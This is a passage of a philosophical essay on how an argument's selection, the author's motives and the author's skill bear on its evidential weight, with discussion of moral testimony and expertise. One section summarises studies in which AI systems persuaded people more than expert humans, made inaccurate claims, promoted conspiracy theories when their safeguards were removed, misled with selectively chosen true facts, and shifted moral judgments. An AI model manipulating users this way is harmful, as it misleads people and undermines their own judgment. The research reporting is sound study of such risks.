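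The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that part too. In 1976, Gary Miller showed that if this generalised version is true, every composite number must fail at least one check on a list determined only by the number's size. Mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime, but now a number that passes every check on Miller's list is certainly prime. A reader can run the whole list without wondering how the author chose the checks or the number.

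Lean could also confirm that the shrimp essay's conclusion follows from its premises, once someone had translated them. But the reader has already checked this by hand and doubts only whether the premises are true, so their credence that the argument is sound would stay at 0.36.

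## How the choice of an argument affects its weight

Suppose either of two people could have written the shrimp essay, word for word. One is a biologist who started with no view, spent a year reading about crustaceans, and wrote up the best argument she found on either side. The other is a copywriter paid by a campaign group to argue that eating farmed shrimp is wrong. Which of them wrote the essay doesn't change whether it is sound. But the biologist would have written something else if the evidence had pointed the other way, while the copywriter would have argued for the same conclusion regardless.

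Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) contrasts two people writing about boxes that might contain a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes and then writes at the bottom of a page that there is an 85% chance the diamond is in box B. A clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more, writes the conclusion that owner wants at the bottom of the page, and then fills in the arguments above it. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because it depends on the signs, while the arguer's is only evidence of who paid more.

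That leaves the arguments higher up the page, which may mention real signs.

### Facts that someone has selected

Suppose the arguer isn't allowed to lie, and points out that box B has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If listeners had to raise their credence at every such statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make them believe anything. In a follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky answers that the listener has to take into account both the blue stamp and the arguer's choice to mention it.

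Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the right credence in either bias could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The table gives the credence under three possible rules for choosing them.

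| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Choose three flips in advance and report how they landed | 8 | 0.89 |
| If there are at least three heads, name three of them at random | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Name every flip that landed heads | 1/16 | 0.06 |

Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails. The statement is true in every case, so the difference in what the listener can infer comes only from the speaker's rule. Ten correct Miller–Rabin checks were likewise nearly worthless when a dishonest tester had picked them.

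Selection doesn't affect anything the reader has fully checked, such as the shrimp essay's logic. But the reader's credence that shrimp can suffer may rest on experiments the author picked. Suppose an experiment has a 50% chance of a positive result if shrimp can suffer and a 5% chance if they can't. If the author knows of only one experiment and would have reported it whatever the result, a positive result should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.91. If the author had 20 independent experiments to choose from and would have described a positive one if any existed, the credence should rise only to 0.61. With 100 to choose from, it should stay at about 0.5.

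### The arithmetic of skilled advocacy

The same reasoning applies to whole arguments. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.5 in a conclusion and then reads a convincing argument for it. The reader thinks this author could produce an argument this convincing 60% of the time if the conclusion were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Given 100 true conclusions and 100 false ones, the author could argue this convincingly for 60 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Since 60 of those 70 arguments have true conclusions, the reader's credence should rise to about 0.86.

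If the author were so skilled that the figures were 98% and 90%, there would be 188 convincing arguments, 98 of them for true conclusions, and the credence should rise only to 0.52. The text may be the same in both cases, but the second author's argument is weaker evidence because that author is the better advocate. The same calculation works for soundness if the two figures are for sound and unsound arguments.

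In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) says that an argument for a fixed conclusion is still weak evidence, because a convincing case is hard to make, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one. dkl9 adds that someone who is usually easy to convince of false claims is convinced by the wrong things. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the bottom of the page. The arguer's choice of conclusion is no evidence, but success in defending it is some evidence if success is harder when the conclusion is false. How much harder it is depends on the reader as well as the author.

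A reader can learn more from a skilled advocate's failure than from a weak advocate's. If the first author produces only a feeble argument, the reader's credence should fall from 0.5 to 0.31. If the second, more skilled author does, it should fall to 0.17, because that author would produce only a feeble argument for a true conclusion just 2% of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point in a 2019 post on Econlib, arguing that when a brilliant friend defends a view with mediocre arguments, we should become less confident in the view, since even this friend couldn't do better. One commenter replied that people on social media hardly ever make the best case they can, because they are mostly trying to impress their own side. Another pointed out that people may stop arguing to avoid the social cost of an unpopular view. Both objections are about the figures, since a feeble argument counts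 heavily against a conclusion only if the author was really trying to convince this reader.

In a comment on the filtered-evidence essay, Yudkowsky explains that a listener's credence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener then learns that no more points are coming. Another commenter imagines lightning killing the arguer just after the opening sentence. The listener's credence should hardly move in that case, because the arguer didn't stop for lack of points.

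Skill has the opposite effect when the author is honestly looking for objections. Suppose searchers never find a decisive objection to a true claim, but a skilled searcher finds one to 90% of false claims and a weak searcher to 20%. A reader's credence of 0.5 in the claim should rise to 0.91 if the skilled searcher finds nothing, but only to 0.56 if the weak one finds nothing. If the searcher would have kept quiet about any objection, the credence should stay at 0.5 regardless of skill. A reader therefore needs to know what an author was using their skill for before deciding how much it adds.

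### What silence tells a sceptical reader

Readers can sometimes recover what an advocate leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. The salesman can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proves that, in equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that matters to a buyer who responds sensibly to each report.

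Suppose every author has one study, graded from 1 to 5 for how strongly it supports the author's claim, and all grades are equally common. Readers know this and can confirm the grade of any study they see. If no author showed a study, readers would assume an average grade of 3, so authors with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs. Readers would then assume that the remaining authors had grades between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so authors with a 3 would start showing theirs too. Authors with a 2 would follow, until only those with a 1 had nothing to gain by showing their study. Readers would then be right to assume that anyone who didn't show a study had a 1.

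Milgrom also models a buyer who can take in only a certain number of items, much as a reader may not have time for all the evidence. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. If a campaign group has room for five experiments and the weakest one it presents is unimpressive, a sceptical reader can infer that the ones it left out are no better.

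But these results require the reader to know that the author is holding something back. Milgrom points out that in the main model the buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Readers of an essay can rarely do that. Suppose only 60% of authors have a relevant study, half of those studies are favourable, and authors show only the favourable ones. Readers then can't tell the 30% of authors who are hiding an unfavourable study from the 40% who have nothing to show, so the chance that a silent author is hiding something is only 43%.

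Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* models a similar uncertainty about motives, where an adviser can't lie but may be honest or have an agenda. One example is an academic who would never fabricate results but might present them selectively. A reader who could tell the two kinds of adviser apart would know how suspicious to be of omissions, and so has a reason to want the author's name even when every statement in the text is true.

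### When competing advocates repair the problem

Courts deal with the selection of evidence by hearing both sides. Between them, the prosecution and the defence have a motive to present every piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between interested parties draws out all the relevant information, if the decision-maker can verify what they disclose. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants may not need competition, since scepticism can be enough to draw everything out. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient. But it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication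 and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

Opposed interests help because each side wants to reveal the facts that the other would like to hide. In a debate about shrimp farming, a campaign group will mention eyestalk ablation and a trade body will mention the weak evidence of sentience in farmed species. But the two sides may not be opposed on everything. If a cheap change to slaughter would prevent most of the suffering, a group that wants to end shrimp farming and a trade body that wants to avoid new costs might both prefer not to mention it. Yudkowsky similarly warns that real problems often have many sides, and answers that neither of two opposing camps will find.

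Competition between opposing sides also helps readers less when they can't verify what each side says, or when only one side argues well. If the side with the false claim argues much better, a reader who hears both sides may still end up further from the truth.

### Refusing to be argued into things

The blogger Scott Alexander drew a more drastic lesson in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. Alexander found unorthodox books on ancient history convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that people who can't judge the arguments in a field like this do better to accept what the experts think than to follow whichever argument seems best. The title borrows a psychological term for giving up after learning that one's efforts make no difference.

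The likelihood ratio supports Alexander on this point. If a reader is as likely to be convinced by a false account of ancient history as by a true one, being convinced has a ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's confidence in the account.

This reasoning could be misused to dismiss every good argument. A defender of any orthodoxy could say that a critic is clever and that clever people can make anything sound plausible. Yudkowsky anticipates this abuse and calls it a "Fully General Counterargument", since it works equally well against true and false claims. People who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually know the subject already, including their own side's best points. They therefore have no reason to suppose that the argument leaves out further evidence in their favour, and they have to face the uncomfortable facts it mentions, which are still evidence, as the blue stamp on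 box B is.

The objection succeeds against a blanket policy but not against Alexander's narrower one. False arguments convince a person more often in some subjects than in others, so a reader who is easily fooled about ancient history may be hard to fool about arithmetic. Readers can test how easily they are fooled in a subject by looking for the best case on each side. If each case seems decisive until the reader turns to the other, feeling convinced is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if one case stops being convincing once the reader has seen the other. Yudkowsky even says that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

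A reader who distrusts clever arguments should distrust them whether or not the conclusion is welcome. Otherwise they will keep whatever beliefs they started with, including any they got from an earlier clever argument. Deferring to experts works only if the experts themselves respond to good arguments, so distrusting clever arguments can't be the right policy for everyone.

### AI systems that argue to order

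AI systems can now argue for assigned conclusions more persuasively than skilled people can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rate their agreement again. The AI systems changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

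The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups and AI systems in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

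In a separate experiment, people could give away some of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The AI system raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

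These figures do not show that the AI systems argued for false conclusions or argued badly, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and sound arguments also change minds. To judge how much weight a convincing AI argument deserves, a reader needs to know how often AI systems can be this convincing about true claims and how often about false ones, but an average change of opinion does not measure either rate.

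An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that making AI more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. The researchers had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

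One method in that study relied only on selection. The model drafted at least 12 candidates for each reply, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For freely available models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The same procedure could make a reader's own checks nearly useless, even if they work well on arguments picked at random. Suppose an author writes 12 invalid arguments and can predict which flaws a reader will miss. If the reader misses 20% of flaws, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will pass. If the reader misses only 1%, the chance is 11%.

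*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both figures, because the same AI models argued for and against conspiracy theories. The 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about, and a fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so on average the false side was about as convincing as the true one. Very large changes were more informative, since belief moved by at least 40 points in the assigned direction for 16% of people who heard the case against a theory and only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

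When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11. Part of the reason is that it didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed instructions to promote a theory only 21% of the time, whereas three other leading models did so at least 88% of the time. A model that usually refuses to defend false claims is more like the author with figures of 60% and 10%, so its arguments deserve more weight. But even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o persuaded some people of false theories by choosing facts that were true but misleading. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief down to about 6 points below where it had started.

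AI can also move moral judgments in either direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of acts such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating an act, each person talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half the conversations, the chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other half, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

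Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chatbot argued for strictness, and were 4.7 two weeks later. They fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after it argued for leniency, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, which could produce the same pattern. The neutral conversations can't rule this out by themselves, because their average mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants.

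The chatbot's choice of side depended on the participant's rating, not on anything about the teacher or the pupil. Like the clever arguer's conclusion, that choice was no evidence about how wrong it is to hit a pupil with a ruler. The chatbot's arguments might still have been good, but the experiment can't show whether they were, since nobody has an independent measure of how wrong the act is.

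## Moral premises that a reader cannot check

A biologist can test whether a shrimp avoids a place where it has received electric shocks, but nobody can measure how wrong it is to shock a shrimp. Most moral arguments combine empirical claims, general principles, judgments about particular cases, and decisions about how to weigh competing considerations, and some of these are easier to check than others.

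The first two premises of the shrimp essay, that farmed shrimp can suffer and that farming makes them suffer greatly, are mainly empirical. A reader who can't run experiments and visit farms to check them has to trust people who have. Such trust is no different in ethics from anywhere else. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that no one objects to taking a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. Empirical doubts also lie behind many problems that look purely moral. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, an article about ethicists who advise on patients' care, mentions uncertainty about whether someone is in pain, or whether an old directive still reflects what a patient wants.

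The essay's third premise, that causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong, is a general principle, so a reader can check it by looking for counterexamples. A runner who enters a gruelling race for a bit of fun may cause herself great suffering, but she does nothing wrong. The principle therefore needs an exception for suffering that people choose for themselves. Shrimp don't choose to live on farms, so this exception doesn't affect the essay's argument. But the reader may have missed other counterexamples, so the author's background could matter. If a moral philosopher has spent years looking for exceptions, would have reported any, and found no others, that is better evidence for the principle than the reader's ten-minute search.

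The reader tested the principle against judgments about cases, such as that it is wrong to torment a dog for amusement. The reader can vary the details, by supposing that the tormentor owns the dog or that nobody will ever find out, and see whether the act still seems wrong, but has no other way to check the judgment. Few people need someone else to tell them that tormenting the dog is wrong, but other cases are less obvious, such as whether a joke is racist or only tasteless.

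The words "great" and "small" in the third premise involve a comparison that is easy to miss. Almost everyone agrees that great suffering matters more than a small pleasure. It is much harder to say whether what a shrimp feels as it suffocates is great suffering compared with the pleasure of a meal that someone has looked forward to all week. A reader can test the comparison against trade-offs they already accept, such as killing insects to protect crops, but they may be wrong about those too. Readers probably have to trust an author more on these comparisons than on any other kind of premise, and they may not notice them, because authors often make them only through adjectives.

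An author's word changes a reader's credence most where the reader is most unsure. Suppose the reader thinks the author is 60% likely to be reliable about both biology and ethics, and uses the same figures as before for a reliable source. The author's word then raises the reader's credence that shrimp can suffer from 0.5 to 0.74, and the credence in the principle from 0.9 to 0.96. The first change alone would raise the credence that the argument is sound from 0.36 to 0.53, while the second alone would raise it only to 0.38. The author's moral judgment would matter much more if the reader were unsure about a moral premise, as many people would be about how to weigh a shrimp's suffering against a person's pleasure.

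### Choosing between experts

These calculations require an estimate of how reliable the author is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can make this estimate when two experts disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by other experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

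Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but if the astronomer predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, anyone there can see whether it happens. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices can't assess it and exoteric if they can, so the eclipse prediction starts out esoteric and becomes exoteric on the day. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see whether a repaired unit works. Experts who keep getting such things right are unlikely to be guessing, because there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones.

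Moral claims rarely become exoteric in this way. If a philosopher says that eating farmed shrimp is wrong, no later observation will let everyone check the claim. The nearest equivalent is a lasting change in moral opinion. People who condemned slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it now seem to have been good moral judges. Anyone who is certain that slavery was wrong can count that as a real success, but we are judging those people by our own moral views, and there are too few such cases to rate most living authors.

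Ratings and credentials are also weaker evidence without track records. Goldman argues that once novices have verified a few experts, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend. A medical degree is good evidence of expertise partly because patients can see that doctors cure people. A doctorate in moral philosophy shows that other philosophers approved of the holder's work, but nobody has verified those philosophers' moral judgments in a comparable way. The survey *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* covered 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they were rating their own profession, and they disagreed about what moral expertise consists of.

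*Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* offers a better argument for philosophers, which is that people who understand moral problems better should also judge them better, other things being equal. But other things may not be equal. Mizrahi cites evidence in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

Agreement among experts can be misleading in any field. Suppose a novice knows that one expert, X, believes a claim, and then learns that another expert, Y, believes it too. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio of this news is:

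P(Y believes it | X believes it, it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it, it is false)

If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. That could be the case if Y ran a separate experiment, for example, or looked for objections that X never considered.

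People pick up much of their morality from the families and societies they grow up in, so agreement among a million people on a moral question may be little better evidence than agreement among a few. Agreement is stronger evidence when people start from different assumptions. The clinical ethicists who wrote about their own department follow different moral theories, and they think their competence doesn't depend on which theory is right. If a follower of Kant and a colleague who rejects Kant reach the same verdict about a patient, at least their agreement isn't due to a shared belief in Kant's theory.

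Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's arguments can help a novice. A novice who can assess the premises and the reasoning gains direct support for the conclusion. Otherwise, the novice can watch how the experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick and smooth performance may only show that an expert is a practised debater. The warning applies even more in ethics, since chatbots have changed people's moral judgments in whichever direction the experimenters chose.

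Assessing an issue themselves is more promising for novices in ethics than in science. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this as an extremely unpromising way for novices to settle a dispute between experts, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. But a reader can look for counterexamples to a moral principle without a laboratory, and the runner's case is just as good a counterexample if a novice thinks of it.

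### Whether anyone can test a moral expert

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has called the difficulty of identifying moral experts the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need anyone else's moral advice, and the people who do need it can't tell whether the advice they get is right. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, the problem is worse, because a novice would already have to know which theory that is to recognise an expert by it, and philosophers have never agreed on that.

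The philosopher Sarah McGrath made a related argument about calibrating a judge, which means measuring how accurate the judge is. We can calibrate a weather forecaster because we can find out what the weather was without the forecaster's help. To calibrate a moral judge, we would have to work out the right answers by our own moral reasoning, so we would only be measuring how far the judge agrees with us. Anyone who wants to know how well an AI system judges moral questions faces the same difficulty.

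One of several replies Sliwa (2012) gives in *In defense of moral testimony* is that McGrath's test, whether someone answers controversial questions correctly, wouldn't identify experts in any field. If patients could check who was right about a controversial medical question, it wouldn't be controversial. This is true, but patients can still see whether a doctor's other patients get better, and there is no comparable evidence about moral judges.

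Sliwa also observes that we use our own eyes to test other people's eyesight and our own reasoning to test their mathematics, yet we still trust what they say they saw or proved. This shows that a test need not be completely independent of the faculty it tests. But people agree about almost everything they see, and those who see badly eventually bump into things, whereas moral judges disagree more often and their mistakes are harder to notice.

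Sliwa's most effective reply is that no one has an independent test of their moral judgment, including the reader, so the lack of one gives readers no reason to prefer their own judgment to someone else's. Erich Matthew Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, even argues that we should take seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. If it does, readers who fall back on their own judgment are still relying on other people, such as the parents who taught them right from wrong.

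McGrath's later position leaves more room for learning from others. According to Phillips's (2020) review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, the book adopts the working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in all the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. The calibration argument shows only that a reader's estimate of someone's moral reliability will be rough, not that it should be zero.

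### Partial tests of a moral judge

The simplest test that requires little or no agreement about the disputed question is consistency. Someone who says that it is always wrong to hurt an animal for entertainment, and also that bullfighting is fine, must be wrong about at least one of these if bulls feel pain. A reader can know this without knowing which one is wrong. But consistent views can still be wrong. Someone who thinks that no animal's suffering matters will find it easier to be consistent than someone trying to decide how much a shrimp matters compared with a dog.

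A good judge's verdicts should also stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of two cases. In *Abortion and moral risk*, Moller (2011) noticed an apparent failure of this kind. Academic audiences were consistently more hostile to an argument about moral risk when its main example was abortion than when it was vegetarianism. Moller suggests that the audiences may have lacked diversity of opinion, but allows that the two examples might differ in ways that matter to the argument. Deciding which details are irrelevant can take moral judgment, so this test works best with changes that nobody would defend as relevant, such as reordering the cases.

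Ordinary people may not do well on such tests either. The review post *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveys experimental and other evidence against the reliability of moral judgments, along with several replies, and finds it unclear whether any reply succeeds. Readers therefore have reason to be less sure of their own judgments as well as the author's.

A third test is to ask about settled cases. Suppose careful moral judges get a settled question right 99% of the time and careless ones 90% of the time. A right answer then favours the judge being careful by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, while a wrong answer favours the judge being careless by a ratio of 10. The test is therefore much better at exposing careless judges than at identifying careful ones. Twenty right answers would give a ratio of about 7 if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because one upbringing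 may teach a person all twenty. Someone could also get every settled case right by following local opinion, which doesn't help when local opinion is divided.

Freedom from interest is the easiest of the four to check. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by pharmaceutical companies. In ethics, the test works well for personal questions. Sliwa describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more towards the wedding. The couple would save money if the answer were yes, so a friend with nothing to gain is probably a better judge.

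On public questions, it is harder to find anyone with nothing to gain. A campaigner's job may depend on shrimp farming being wrong, and a farmer's on it being acceptable. A reader who likes eating shrimp also has something to gain, so this test counts against the reader's own judgment too. If a neutral friend finds the essay's moral premises more convincing than such a reader does, the reader should suspect that appetite is part of the reason.

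### Moral deference and moral evidence

Philosophers who object to moral deference need not deny that other people's moral views are evidence. Hills, one of the best-known critics, gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend who is usually reliable, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong.

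Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why a moral claim is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, in this case and similar ones. Eleanor may be right about meat but not know what to think about eating eggs. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if a person does it for the reasons that make it right, but Eleanor would be giving up meat because of what her friend said. Robert Hopkins, whose view Hills summarises, suggests people may have no right to a moral belief unless they are aware of the reasons it is true.

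Neither objection implies that the friend is likely to be wrong. Hills sets up the problem by asking what could be wrong with trusting moral testimony if people can gain knowledge from it. A student learning algebra has a good reason not to look at the answers in the back of the book, even though they are excellent evidence. Similarly, Eleanor could have a duty to seek understanding even if her friend's view is good evidence that eating meat is wrong. She can become more confident that it is wrong and keep thinking about why. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that the value of understanding doesn't support a general rule against relying on moral testimony, even during a longer inquiry.

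Eleanor may also have to decide what to eat tonight. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If an expert is more likely to be right than she is, this duty can require her to defer. Enoch explains our discomfort with deference by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments, which respond to what makes an act wrong, such as an animal's pain, and not to the bare fact that it is wrong. We would feel a similar discomfort about any evidence that showed an act was wrong without showing why, such as a bell that rang whenever someone was about to do something wrong. It would be very reckless to ignore such a bell, even though living by it would be odd.

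Sliwa denies that there is any general problem with moral testimony, and argues that the troubling examples are troubling for other reasons. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. It is shocking that he needs to ask, but since he doesn't know, phoning is better than guessing. In other examples, people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later.

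According to Sliwa, Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one friend's answer to a controversial question when other thoughtful friends would have said the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a painting when distinguished art experts disagree about whether it is by Monet. The owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. This is right if the owner already knows how the experts divide, because one expert's opinion then adds no new information. But if Eleanor had no idea what thoughtful people believe about meat, her friend's view should change her credence a little, though not settle the question.

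*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, which is that moral deference seems suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone no better placed to judge than we are. That would be a good reason not to replace our own view with theirs, but we could still give theirs some weight.

### Experience as evidence

Sometimes there is good reason to think another person is better placed to judge a moral premise. Karen Jones's 1999 paper "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" describes Peter, who lived in a cooperative house that admitted new members only by unanimous vote. The women in the house turned down several male applicants as sexist. Peter opposed sexism but was bad at recognising it unless it was blatant, and often couldn't see what the women saw. He thought it would be irresponsible to simply take their word, so he came to regard the decisions as unjust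 and moved out. Jones argues that he should have accepted the women's testimony.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the women notice something wrong with 80% of sexist applicants and Peter with only 30%, and that each mistakenly objects to 10% of the others. Peter starts with a credence of 0.3 that an applicant is sexist, and the interview gives him no cause for concern. He should lower his credence only to 0.25, because he would probably have noticed nothing either way. When the women then say that the applicant is sexist, his credence should rise to 0.73, assuming that they and Peter make their mistakes independently. If he wrongly thought he was as perceptive as the women, he would end up at 0.43 and probably vote to admit the applicant.

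Wiland (1999) objects that Peter might be accepting only a nonmoral fact from the women, that the applicant treated men and women differently, and then applying his own principle that such treatment is generally wrong. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, answers that almost all our norms of behaviour distinguish between the sexes, so learning only that the applicant did so wouldn't tell Peter much. Jones seems right, since Peter can't see which differences matter. But even if Wiland were right, the women's testimony would still be evidence about the applicant that Peter didn't have.

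Peter does not know how to apply a moral term. Sliwa compares this skill to reading an X-ray, which takes practice, and notes that people's lives give them practice with different moral distinctions. A student from a minority group may be better than white classmates at telling whether a remark is racist. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice in judging what is fair. A speaker's social position can therefore be evidence of how well they recognise a particular wrong.

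Sliwa adds that position guarantees nothing, and that a woman may see sexism where there is none. Someone can be sensitive to a wrong without being reliable about it. A person who objects to 95% of sexist remarks and 60% of harmless ones misses very little sexism, but their objections have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The women in Peter's house miss more, but their objections have a ratio of 8. A reader has to estimate both rates, and prejudice can distort the estimates.

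People who have experienced a wrong often have an interest in the question too, so the test of freedom from interest may count against the best-informed speakers. An interested witness who notices the wrong may be more useful than a neutral one who misses it. Goldman mentions a worry raised by feminist epistemologists that if a field excludes certain viewpoints, its researchers may fail to collect relevant evidence or to see its significance.

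Farmed shrimp may suffer, but they can't testify about it. A farm worker who has spent years killing shrimp knows a lot about how they react and may have noticed things that experimenters missed. But this experience is mainly of shrimp behaviour, and it gives the worker no obvious advantage in weighing a shrimp's suffering against a diner's pleasure.

Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers from more privileged groups should defer to marginalised people about certain moral aspects of their marginalisation, even when doing philosophy. To answer the objection that philosophers are supposed to be critical, Chamberlain proposes that they hold continuing discussions with marginalised people, starting from a position of trust. In Bayesian terms, they would start with a high estimate of the speakers' reliability, which the discussions could change.

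A related objection is that deference can let people avoid thinking for themselves. Someone who always answers moral questions by quoting a person with the right experience may never learn to recognise the wrong themselves, or may quote only people who say what they want to hear. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, accepts that testimony can give people moral knowledge but argues that a false moral belief doesn't excuse wrongdoing. On that view, someone who does wrong after trusting a bad adviser isn't excused by that trust.

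The objection is good against people who accept the testimony and think no further. But Peter could accept that an applicant is sexist and still have to think about whether one member should be able to veto an application. He could also ask the women what they noticed and learn to notice it himself. Jones and Schroeter (2014) warn of the opposite danger, that people who refuse even limited deference and trust themselves too much make it harder to deliberate together. Refusing to trust the women didn't improve Peter's understanding of sexism, and it ended his discussions with them.

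### If there are no moral truths

Some philosophers deny that there are moral truths. If every claim that something is wrong is false, the shrimp essay has a false premise, so it is unsound. If such claims only express attitudes and are neither true nor false, the essay can't be sound in the usual sense. We could ask at most whether its empirical premises are true, whether its conclusion follows, and whether the reader accepts its moral premises or would after careful reflection.

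A speaker could still be evidence about all three. The biologist would be as useful as before on whether shrimp can suffer. On the moral premises, the best source might be someone who shares the reader's basic values and has thought about shrimp for longer, because that person's views are a good guide to what the reader would conclude with more thought. A brilliant moral philosopher with very different values might be no guide to that.

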